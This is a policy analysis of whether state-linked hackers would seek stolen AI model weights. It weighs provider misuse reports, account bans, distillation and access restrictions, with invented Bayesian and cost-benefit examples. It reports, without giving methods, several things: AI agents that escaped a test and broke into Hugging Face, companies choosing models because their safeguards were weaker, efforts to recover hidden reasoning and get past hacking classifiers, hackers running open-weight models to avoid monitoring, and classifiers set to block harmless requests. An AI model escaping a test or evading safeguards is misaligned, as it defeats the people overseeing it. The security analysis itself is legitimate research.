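A delay of a few months hardly matters for most espionage. GTG-1002 ran its campaign in September 2025 with whatever version of Claude was available then. Since June 2026, anyone has been able to download a model that, by CAISI's measure, matches the hacking ability of the February 2026 Claude. Test scores are not the same as successful break-ins, but a group that wanted to repeat the campaign could probably do it today without an account. If attackers usually get in through a weak password or an old flaw, as they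 did in the Cairn campaign, a more capable model will mostly find the same openings.

Hackers' skill may limit them more than the models they use. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that many of the AI-made exploits and malware that researchers have seen aren't very good, and that the skill needed to use AI at scale hasn't caught up with the desire to use it. Hackers who can't yet get the most out of GLM-5.2 would gain little from a stolen model that is six months more advanced.

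Some agencies may also care more about adapting a model than about having the newest one. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, thought China's military had probably recognised the limits of general-purpose models for intelligence work and was prioritising models fine-tuned for it. An agency can fine-tune downloaded weights on its own secret files. For a narrow task such as sorting intercepted messages, training on the right material could easily make up for being a few months behind the newest models.

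The gap matters most in the search for unknown flaws, because attackers are racing defenders to find them. Anthropic and OpenAI give their strongest hacking abilities to trusted defenders first. If those defenders examine a router's software with a better model, they may find and fix a flaw months before a free model could discover it. Spies could then use the flaw only against victims who haven't installed the fix. Model quality also seems to matter against difficult targets. The Cairn hackers appear to have compared their models and switched to DeepSeek's stronger version when targets resisted the lighter one. An elite unit that needs new flaws in well-defended products therefore has more reason to want the best closed model than a group that relies on old flaws.

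### Distillation as a sign of unmet demand

Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all had capable models of their own, yet they opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude and took millions of its answers. This suggests that they found their own models inadequate. On this reading, distillation doesn't satisfy the demand for closed models and is the most visible evidence of it. A company willing to commit fraud on this scale might also be glad to have the weights.

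The reply is that these companies want the abilities, and distillation supplies them in a more convenient form. Moonshot can publish, sell and improve Kimi as its own product, but it could hardly release a copy of Claude under its own name. Distillation has also been cheap and carried little risk, since the usual penalty is the loss of some accounts. Nothing links the hackers to the distillation campaigns, but they can download the resulting models.

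This view is convincing for released models, as long as the accounts keep working. Distillation depends on access to the teacher model, and American companies are making that access less useful. The three agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that training on them improves the student model less. If this works, the free models will fall further behind, and the downloaded model that was worth $42 million to the invented agency will be worth less compared with a stolen copy.

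Stolen weights would also help a company with distillation. It would no longer need accounts that the developer could ban, and it could record the teacher model's full reasoning and the probability assigned to every possible next token. It could then publish a student model trained on those outputs instead of the stolen model, which would make the theft much harder to prove. China's AI industry could therefore have a use for stolen weights while the country's hackers are content with DeepSeek.

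This view is weakest for restricted models. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. A state without access to these models can't collect their answers, so if it wants their abilities it has to wait for someone to build an equivalent. The wait may be short, judging by claims from two Chinese companies, though both have an interest in sounding close to the frontier. According to Axios, Zhipu's founder, Jie Tang, said publicly that the company would probably have an open model to rival Fable before the end of 2026, and 360 Technology said it had already developed its own version of Mythos.

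Other states' access to new Chinese open-weight models depends on what China decides. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that policy analysts think regulation may change soon, as Beijing weighs the security risks of publishing such capable models. If Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, China's own agencies could presumably still get the models. Hackers in Russia, Iran and North Korea would keep the versions they had already downloaded, but those would fall further behind with every new closed release.

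## How much provider reports can show about demand

Supporters of all three views can cite the same hackers. GTG-10007, the group in Changsha, used Claude accounts to look for unknown flaws. Renting access may have been good enough for the group, it may not yet have learned how much it was revealing, or it may not yet have set up a downloaded model. Anthropic's account fits all three explanations. More cases like this would do little to show which is right, because AI companies see only part of what hackers do and choose what to publish.

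### Who gets caught

A state hacker appears in a provider report only if the hacker uses that company's model, the company notices, its investigators connect the account to a government, and the company decides to publish. Hackers who care most about secrecy never open an account, so they can't appear. Just Security, a law and policy website, observed that GTG-1002's campaign came to light only because the group used a proprietary model, which let Anthropic watch the group and cut it off.

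Suppose that ten state groups use AI heavily, five through commercial accounts and five on their own servers. Providers could report on at most the first five, all of which would seem content to use commercial models. Someone who read only those reports would conclude that every state group tolerates being monitored by providers, when half of them don't. This bias favours the view that commercial access makes stealing weights unnecessary.

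Companies are also more likely to catch noisy users. GTG-1002's claim to be doing security testing worked for a while, but Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. Lawfare contrasts that campaign with SilkParasite, an espionage group documented by the security company Bitdefender. SilkParasite uses AI to support its hacking but puts stealth first, and it regularly changes its servers, encryption material and file names. If a group that careful sent a commercial model a few requests a day, it would be much harder to detect than a group sending several a second.

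An attempt to steal weights might not appear in a company's misuse reports even if the company discovered it. The thief would probably target the company's internal network or employees, while the investigators who write these reports mostly study customer accounts. Google's reports cover somewhat more, because Google Threat Intelligence Group also tracks misuse of other companies' AI tools and draws on investigations of break-ins.

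### Hackers who move to their own models

In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier predicted that companies would soon lose their brief view of how attackers use AI. Commenting in June 2025 on a new OpenAI report, he thought that the models had not been good enough a year earlier and that attackers would be running them locally a year later.

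Kang Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argued in September 2026 that hackers were becoming harder to observe. TeamT5 had found that Chinese groups were using DeepSeek. Lee considered this finding more consequential than the nearly autonomous attack on Taiwan's government because it showed how easily AI could change who can see an attacker.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*, describes China-linked hackers who run models inside cloud systems they have broken into, using the victim's computing power. The models are open-weight, according to Morris, in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*, and running them this way keeps the hackers away from commercial services that could monitor or refuse them. China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations. Antipov (2026), in *Свой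 офлайн-ИИ вместо ChatGPT* ("Its own offline AI instead of ChatGPT"), reports that the North Korean group Kimsuky has built its own offline AI tools for secrecy. Kimsuky overlaps with Emerald Sleet, one of the five groups that Microsoft and OpenAI named in 2024, so OpenAI could once watch at least some of Kimsuky's members.

Schneier has been about half right so far. GTG-20006 was still running its operations on Claude in 2026, and UNC5673 was still pooling accounts. But if provider reports describe fewer state hackers in 2027, that won't necessarily mean state hackers have lost interest in AI.

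Researchers can sometimes still observe hackers who leave the commercial services. Unit 42, for example, read one hacker's session logs on an exposed server. But investigators who have only the traces of an attack often can't tell which model the attackers used, and CNAS (2026) points out that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack relied on new AI abilities or on conventional methods. So if a state were already running a stolen copy of Claude, its victims would find malware and missing files, but probably nothing that identified the model.

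### Cases chosen for novelty

Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel it has found. Such cases are useful for warning defenders, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many state hackers use its models. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, noted that the company gave no broader figures on how much misuse it detects. If Anthropic published two state cases one year and four the next, the number of state hackers using its models might have doubled, or the company might have hired more investigators. The study of 832 banned accounts is less selective, but it does not distinguish state hackers from criminals.

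Provider reports also favor novel uses, such as agents that rebuild malware. They are less likely to describe a group that tried Claude for a month, found it unhelpful and went back to its old tools, or one that has used a model for the same routine job for two years. Those cases would be just as relevant to whether states want the weights. Readers therefore see a lot of ambitious early use but learn little about how often it turns into a lasting need.

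### What the companies stand to gain

Anthropic and Google both sell AI for defence against the attacks they describe. Anthropic ended its report on GTG-1002 by arguing that it should keep releasing models that hackers can use this way because the same abilities are crucial for defence. It urged security teams to try using AI for defence and mentioned that its own investigators had used Claude extensively on the case. Google Threat Intelligence Group published its November 2026 findings on a page where readers can also book a demonstration of Google's threat-intelligence product.

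The companies have political interests too. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* relays the suspicion that the GTG-1002 report was marketing or messaging about the US-China AI race. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs mentions a wider accusation that AI companies generate panic to show how powerful their models are.

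These interests give a company reason to exaggerate how much its model helped a hacker, and perhaps to prefer cases that involve China. They give it less reason to invent a case, since admitting that spies used its product is embarrassing. A company could cite a foiled attempt to steal its weights when arguing for government protection, but news that a thief had come close would alarm its customers and investors. These conflicting incentives make a company's silence about theft hard to interpret.

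Bad publicity could also reduce the number of reports. Martin quotes David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google. Agranovich complains that some coverage would blame Claude without mentioning that the public knows of the misuse only because Anthropic investigated it. He expects companies to stop sharing such findings unless someone encourages or requires them to continue. His job at Google means he is not neutral, but his prediction is plausible.

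### The dispute over GTG-1002

Outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 when it came out in November 2025. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other organisations can look for on their own networks. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* contrasted the report with an advisory on Chinese espionage from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its foreign partners, which did include detailed indicators. Without such indicators for GTG-1002, defenders could not tell whether the group had attacked them too.

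Some critics went further. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the security expert Daniel Card dismissed the affair as marketing. Another, Dan Tentler, did not believe that attackers could get a model to do things that other users can't. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) cites people who called the report "made up". Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the results were.

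Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that the company had privately shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements. He also gave some of the reasons for blaming China. The group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets suited the goals of the Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Office hours are easy to fake, though, and outsiders can't judge the overlaps without the details, some of which Klein said had to stay secret.

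Logan Graham of Anthropic testified about the campaign at a congressional hearing on 17 December 2025. Rob Lee treats it as established fact in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, written for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. MITRE added the campaign to its catalogue, but its entry closely follows Anthropic's account and seems to rest on it, so the entry is not independent confirmation.

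Other cases give better support and make it easy to believe that a model could do most of the hands-on work in such a campaign, even if nobody outside Anthropic can check the figure of 80 to 90 percent. Researchers at New York University had already built a similar framework in 2025, using a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. The Cairn campaign of 2026 worked in much the same way with Chinese models.

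Anthropic also answered part of the criticism by including indicators of compromise in its September 2026 report. Outside evidence supports the report's account of one group, GTG-20006. Microsoft had published its own investigation of the hotel wifi attacks in July and linked them to a branch of Midnight Blizzard. This is stronger evidence of Anthropic's competence as an investigator than of the details of the GTG-1002 case.

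Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a major American model, run by a company likely to notice them, when they had private models of their own. "So they did want to be seen," Saade concluded, perhaps as a message to Washington. If Saade is right, the campaign doesn't show which model the hackers prefer for secret work, let alone whether they want its weights.

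Later cases make Saade's explanation less likely. GTG-10007 exposed its collection of unknown flaws to Anthropic, which would be a lot to give up to send a message. Convenience or carelessness better explains what both groups did, and neither implies a strong wish for a private copy of a model.

### Hackers and likely thieves

The people who order the theft of a model's weights may not care what a hacking team thinks of Claude. AI companies are one possible customer for stolen weights, since the firms named in the advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI were already copying American models.

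China's military may also want stolen model weights. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that military researchers had Claude write 16 tools for suppressing air defences, aimed at Taiwan, and draft anti-torpedo specifications. The Cipher Brief says China's military already uses American open-weight models and would probably use stolen ones too. Anthropic's reports on weapons research and distillation may therefore be better evidence of who would want a stolen model than its reports on hacking.

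The people who carry out a theft may be different again. An intelligence officer can recruit an employee of an AI company without using a chatbot. Hackers for hire attack the targets their clients choose. The contractor that Kang Lee describes, which worked for both the Ministry of State Security and the army, broke into US Department of Energy laboratories and the National Institutes of Health in September 2024. Either client could have asked for a model's weights, regardless of which AI tools the contractor preferred.

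### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence of this kind should change the probability of a claim. It multiplies the odds that the claim is true by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that a particular state is actively seeking a closed model's weights. The figures are invented, and the starting odds are even, a probability of 50 percent.

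| Observation | Probability if the state is seeking weights | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it is seeking weights, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its hackers use hosted models heavily | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft by it | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 44% |

The odds after both steps are 1 × 1.12 × 0.71, or about 0.80 to 1, which is a probability of 0.80 / 1.80, or 44 percent.

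The first step is small because almost any state with capable hackers would be using hosted models by now, whether or not it wanted to steal one. Its direction is also open to dispute, since it depends on the assumption that a state keen enough on AI to want the weights is also slightly more likely to use accounts. Someone who thinks that accounts replace theft could swap the two probabilities, which would make the first step lead to 47 percent instead of 53.

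The second step is larger but still modest, because a state could seek weights for years without the public hearing of it. It might still be preparing, or it might have failed or succeeded without anyone noticing. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026), one group secretly took data from North American research institutions for more than a year. The probability in the other column is slightly below 1 because a state with no interest in weights might pick them up in a wider break-in, or investigators might blame the wrong country.

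A publicly confirmed theft would be far more informative than the absence of one. On the same figures, the probability of a confirmed theft is 0.30 if the state is seeking weights and 0.02 if it is not. That ratio of 15 would raise the probability that the state is seeking weights from 53 to 94 percent.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that heavy use of accounts doesn't affect the chance of a theft becoming public, which is only roughly true. The result depends much more on the starting probability than on this assumption. Someone who starts at 20 percent ends at 17, and someone who starts at 80 percent ends at 76, so two people who disagreed before reading the provider reports will still disagree afterwards.

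### Evidence that would help more

Evidence is useful if it is much more likely to appear when a state wants the weights than when it doesn't. An attempt to break into the systems where an AI company stores them is one example. Suppose the public would learn of such an attempt with probability 0.20 if the state were seeking weights and 0.02 if it were not. A single report would raise the estimated probability that the state is seeking weights from 44 to 89 percent.

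Morris mentions a group, tracked since 2023, that has targeted proprietary AI research in North America. This bears more directly on demand for stolen weights than any number of Claude accounts, but AI research also includes code and experimental results. The files the group looked for once it was inside would help show whether it wanted weights. Attempts to recruit the few employees who can copy the weights would also be informative. Approaches to researchers in general would be less so, because researchers might be wanted for their ideas.

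Contracts, target lists or court filings could show who ordered the theft of model weights. A hacking agency might have asked for them partly because of its experience with hosted models, but if the request came from an AI laboratory, the hackers' own use of those models would be mostly irrelevant.

Investigators might also detect a stolen copy in use if an operation showed abilities that only a restricted model has and the provider found no matching activity on its own service. If investigators could prompt the model behind a hacking tool, they could compare its outputs with those of known models, as Zhang and colleagues did with resellers.

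Most of this evidence would come from secret investigations or luck. Loss of access is easier to study because providers can sometimes see whether banned users come back.

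## How state-linked users responded when access was tightened

To learn what a product competes with, economists look at what buyers do when it is out of stock. Bans, stronger refusals and withdrawn models create similar shortages for state hackers. A hacker's use of Claude reveals only a first choice, but losing the account forces a second, which could be stealing model weights or switching to an easier substitute.

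If the hypothetical agency described earlier lost every account, its gain from theft would rise only from $5 million to $8 million, because it could switch to a downloaded model. But suppose an AI company announces a much better model and won't let the agency use it. If a copy of that model would be worth $80 million to the agency and its best alternative is still worth $45 million, the agency would gain $35 million by stealing it. Withholding a new model can therefore encourage theft much more than closing accounts on old ones.

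None of these shortages is a proper experiment, which would cut off some users at random and compare them with the rest. Companies ban people for what they have been doing, and they catch only some of them. A US government order of 12 June 2026 came closer, because it led Anthropic to cut off every user of two models at once. But most users lost access for less than three weeks, which is probably too short to plan a break-in at a well-guarded company, let alone carry one out.

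### New accounts after a ban

When Anthropic banned one of Alibaba's two main pools of fraudulent accounts, Alibaba switched to the other so quickly that the second pool was probably ready beforehand. A ban like this is a weak test of how users respond to losing access, because a user who gets the same model back almost at once doesn't need a substitute.

Other Chinese users have been just as hard to remove. Just Security describes campaigns by three Chinese companies in which new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites a House Foreign Affairs Committee finding that Chinese users and firms kept their access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad after American companies tightened access in response to DeepSeek's distillation.

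When Anthropic barred Chinese-owned businesses in September 2025, a lawyer quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ expected a modest effect, partly because many of the businesses were already choosing Chinese models. An Anthropic executive put the effect on revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Alibaba's later traffic suggests that at least some of the lost demand came back through unofficial accounts.

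Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a pool so that it can act against all of that organisation's accounts together. It can also require proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from China, Russia or Iran. Osawa mentions the co-founder of a Beijing startup who lost access to Claude Code soon after the checks began but could not be sure why. How such people respond would be more informative than a switch between pools, because a verified identity is harder to replace than an email address. A government could presumably get round the checks more easily than a startup.

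Users can also keep the same model and try to get around the restriction. After Anthropic began hiding Claude's full reasoning, one AI company tried to recover it with more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different method. Most failed, and the company based a larger campaign on the few that worked. Stolen weights would have given the company all the reasoning it wanted, but the test requests must have cost far less than stealing the weights would have.

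### Zhipu gives up on Fable

Zhipu had working accounts and tried to use Claude Fable to produce examples of skilled hacking for training GLM 5.3, but Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results and Zhipu gave up on Fable. Its employees then got solutions from another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic found that they chose these models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

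This is better evidence than Alibaba's switch, because Zhipu had to accept a real change and Anthropic knows why Zhipu made the choice. Zhipu chose Opus 4.6 even though Anthropic had since released Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Zhipu was using 4.8 to collect other training material. So at least for grading answers about hacking, Zhipu preferred the older model because it cooperated and the newer one did not.

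When Anthropic blocks a request to Fable 5, it now sends the request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that small AI systems called classifiers screen requests for dangerous hacking tasks. The company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error, so ordinary programmers are also diverted.

If the US agencies are right that Moonshot used data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the safeguards did not stop every Chinese company from using the model. Moonshot may have wanted general abilities, which safeguards against hacking largely don't restrict. A hacking unit would want the abilities they do restrict, so it would be in Zhipu's position rather than Moonshot's.

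### Defenders who downloaded a model

The best-documented move to an open-weight model involves people with no hostile purpose. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how investigators first tried to use commercial models to read a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The investigators then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

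According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the intruder was a group of OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test. Hugging Face didn't know this when it chose GLM-5.2.

The Hugging Face case shows how easy it is to download a model instead of stealing one. In the middle of an emergency, the company replaced its first-choice models without negotiating with anyone, and the result was good enough. It also found that running the model itself kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on its own systems, and it now advises other defenders to have their own model ready before an attack. A spy agency that downloads a model only because Claude refused a request could likewise find that it values the privacy, and keep using the downloaded model even if Claude later becomes more helpful. The case can't show whether an agency would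 steal a model, because Hugging Face would never have considered doing so.

Hackers would get at least as much help from GLM-5.2. CAISI found that the model's safeguards allow assistance with developing exploits. In June, nine days after the model's release, Jason Baker of GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to get past what safeguards it had. Baker was probably describing mostly criminals, but a state group can read the same forums.

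### The model that most people could not use

Anthropic's Mythos is closest to the $80 million model in the example. In April, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected partners, so that the software industry had time to prepare for its capabilities (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. By June, the partners had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

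| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces that it will add about 150 more |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5; a few partners get Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone |
| 26 June | The US government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
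| 30 June | The government lifts its controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, except where Anthropic does not offer its models |

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. In passages quoted on Slashdot, Bloomberg's source said that one person had access through a job at an Anthropic contractor, and that the group also used common tools for searching the internet. The forum was a Discord channel for people who look for information about unreleased models.

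The evidence for this episode is fairly strong. Bloomberg had documents, screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond an outside supplier's systems. The source said the group had not used the model for hacking, which is harder to check.

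The group did not take the weights and apparently did not need to. If hobbyists could borrow a contractor's access to a restricted model, an intelligence service probably could too, and each new partner gives it another place to try. But by default, Anthropic keeps data from customers' use of Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse, so spies who borrowed access would leave a record on the company's most closely watched service.

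### A request from China

The New York Times reported that a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos at a private meeting in Singapore, and that the company refused. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* adds that the Carnegie Endowment hosted the meeting, an unofficial dialogue of the kind that can prepare the way for formal talks. American officials told the Times they believed Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, but the accounts of the meeting don't include any proof of it.

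If the officials are right, the Chinese government wanted Mythos enough to ask an American company for it. The request doesn't show what the government would have done with the model. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, reports that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as dangers to Chinese infrastructure. A government with that fear could want the model for defense, to find flaws in its own networks before an American agency did. It could also use the same flaws to attack other countries.

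Anthropic's refusal is a better test of demand for the weights than any ban on Alibaba, because a Chinese agency cannot get Mythos just by opening more accounts. Chen's article suggests that the ministry in charge of much of China's foreign spying takes the model seriously. The ministry's response to the refusal is unknown. It may have looked for a partner's login, waited for a Chinese equivalent, or started planning a theft.

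### The June order and the suspicion of Chinese access

The order of 12 June required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

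Anthropic attributes the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic tested weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed Anthropic for refusing to fix the problem. Neither public explanation involved a Chinese group.

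The news site Semafor cited one unnamed person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it gained access or how the White House knew. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when discussing the order with the company.

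Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) describes Semafor's report differently, as a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had used the method Amazon found. That method worked on Fable 5, which was on sale for three days to anyone in a permitted country, so the group would have needed only an account. Mythos itself was restricted to a small number of partners, and the group would have had to get past that restriction to use it. In both versions, the suspicion was that the group had used a hosted model, and nobody quoted in these reports suggested that it had taken weights.

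The suspicion that a Chinese group used Mythos remains unconfirmed. Anthropic's September report, which covers the period, found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos and no attempts to distil Mythos. That makes heavy use less likely, but a few careful sessions under a real customer's name might have escaped notice.

Access returned in stages. An unnamed source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions would get Mythos 5 on 26 June (*US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, South China Morning Post, 2026). The government later lifted the controls, on terms set out in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, and Lutnick kept the power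 to reimpose the controls. Mythos has stayed restricted since then, and Anthropic offers the newest version only to vetted security teams and life scientists (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

### Where users went in June

No published figures show where state-linked users of Fable 5 went during the shortage, which should have revealed many users' second choices. Few state-linked users can have come to depend on the model in three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the easiest response was to go back to whatever they had been using the week before.

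Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days into the shortage. In *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, Shen (2026) presented the shutdown as an opportunity for the Chinese company. Any rise in GLM-5.2's use that month could have come from the shutdown, the attention a strong new model gets anyway, or both. Leicht told Axios (*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026) that Chinese models, especially open ones that carry relatively little risk, would be an attractive back-up for some purposes.

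Friendly governments reacted as well. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to secure its own AI. They had lost access through no fault of their own, but they did not ask for Claude's weights. Hostile governments have even less reason to trust an American supplier, and they could use methods, such as theft, that European lawmakers would not propose in public.

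### Who switched, and who could have stolen

Alibaba found other accounts, Zhipu found models that refused fewer requests, and Hugging Face downloaded one. Each took an option that was easier than theft. This supports the view that when a company tightens access to models it has already released, good substitutes prevent most of the added demand for stolen weights.

But none of the three is an intelligence service. Alibaba and Zhipu wanted material for training their own models, and Zhipu could get it from any strong model that answered its questions. The few users with closer links to a state behaved in much the same way. The covert biology platform sent another company's model questions that Claude would probably refuse, and regained access to Claude within days of losing it. After ChatGPT refused to help the Chinese police user, that user went ahead with the campaign anyway. Neither seems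 to have been able to order a theft, so their choices show what people do when accounts and downloads are their only options.

Switching to theft would also be by far the hardest response to detect. Anthropic can recognise a banned customer who comes back, and security firms sometimes find an open-weight model in a hacker's logs, but someone who starts cultivating an employee at an AI company leaves no such trace, perhaps for years. A state that decided to steal Mythos when Anthropic announced it in April 2026 could easily still be preparing in December.

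The open-weight alternative is also weakest at the work Mythos does best. In July the American and British AI safety institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks from ExploitBench, a set of software-hacking challenges. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. K3 would therefore be a poor substitute for an agency that needs this ability and can't use Mythos.

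State hackers' free options could also get worse. Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of GLM 5.3 because of the risk that people would use them for hacking. If Chinese companies begin to hold back their best hacking models as Anthropic does, hackers in Russia or North Korea may find Zhipu a more tempting target for theft than Anthropic, especially if Zhipu's weights are less well guarded.

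## What a stolen copy would be worth and what it would cost

The calculations for the invented agency so far assume that theft always succeeds. In practice a theft can fail or be discovered, and a stolen copy loses its advantage as free models improve. With time and risk included, whether theft is worthwhile depends heavily on how much an agency values secrecy and how quickly free models catch up.

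### The calculation

Suppose that in month t a stolen copy is worth Vₜ to a state and the best alternative is worth Bₜ. The alternative is either a hosted account or an open-weight model on the state's own machines, whichever is better that month. If the copy stays ahead for T months, its total advantage is

G = the sum of (Vₜ − Bₜ) for t = 1 to T

The state gets this advantage, and pays to run the copy, only if the theft works. It pays for the attempt in any case, and investigators might catch it in any case. Its expected gain is therefore

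N = q × (G − R) − C − p × L

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | A month, counted from the theft |
| T | The number of months for which the copy stays ahead of the alternatives |
| Vₜ | The value of the copy's work in month t, before running costs |
| Hₜ | The value of a hosted account, after fees, bans, refusals and the harm from exposed prompts |
| Oₜ | The value of the best open-weight model, after running costs |
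| Bₜ | The larger of Hₜ and Oₜ |
| G | The copy's total advantage |
| R | The cost of running the copy for T months |
| q | The probability that the theft succeeds |
| C | The cost of the attempt |
| p | The probability of getting caught |
| L | The loss from getting caught, for example through sanctions or retaliation |
| N | The expected gain; the state should attempt the theft if this is above zero |

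The value of a month's work includes later benefits, such as those from a software flaw that the agency finds now and uses next year.

Hosted access raises Hₜ, and therefore often Bₜ, which makes a stolen copy less worth having. But an agency with hosted access also learns how much it can do with a capable model, which raises its estimate of Vₜ. As in the earlier calculations, the gap in value between the copy and the alternative can widen even when both values rise by the same proportion.

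### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented and in millions of dollars. An agency values a stolen copy's work at 10 a month. An account for the same model is worth 9 − s a month. Fees, bans and refusals lower the value from 10 to 9, and s is the harm from showing prompts to the provider. The agency would pay at most s a month for secrecy.

The best open-weight model is worth 4 in the first month, rising by 1 a month to 9 in the sixth. From the seventh month it is as good as the copy, which then adds nothing. Running the copy costs 0.5 a month, or 3 over the six months. The theft costs 4 to attempt and has an even chance of success. The agency has a 10 percent chance of getting caught and the penalty is 30, so the expected penalty is 3.

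If the agency doesn't care about secrecy, the account is at least as good as the open-weight model in all six months. The copy adds 1 a month, or 6 in total:

N = 0.5 × (6 − 3) − 4 − 3 = −5.5

The agency should keep its account. The result changes as it puts more value on secrecy:

| Monthly value of secrecy (s) | Monthly value of an account (Hₜ) | Copy's total advantage (G) | Expected gain from theft (N) |
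|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 | −5.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 11 | −3.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 15 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | +1.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 21 | +2.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 21 | +2.0 |

The decision reverses when secrecy is worth about 2.7 a month, a little over a quarter of what the copy is worth. Raising the value of secrecy above 5 makes no further difference, because the agency would then use the open-weight model from the first month, which is as private as a stolen copy.

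The result can reverse if the free models catch up after five months instead of six. The copy's largest possible advantage would then be 15 and N would be at most −0.75, so theft would not be worthwhile however much the agency valued secrecy. Distillation could make that one-month difference, since the NSA, CISA and FBI say it significantly shortens the time Chinese companies need to develop a frontier model.

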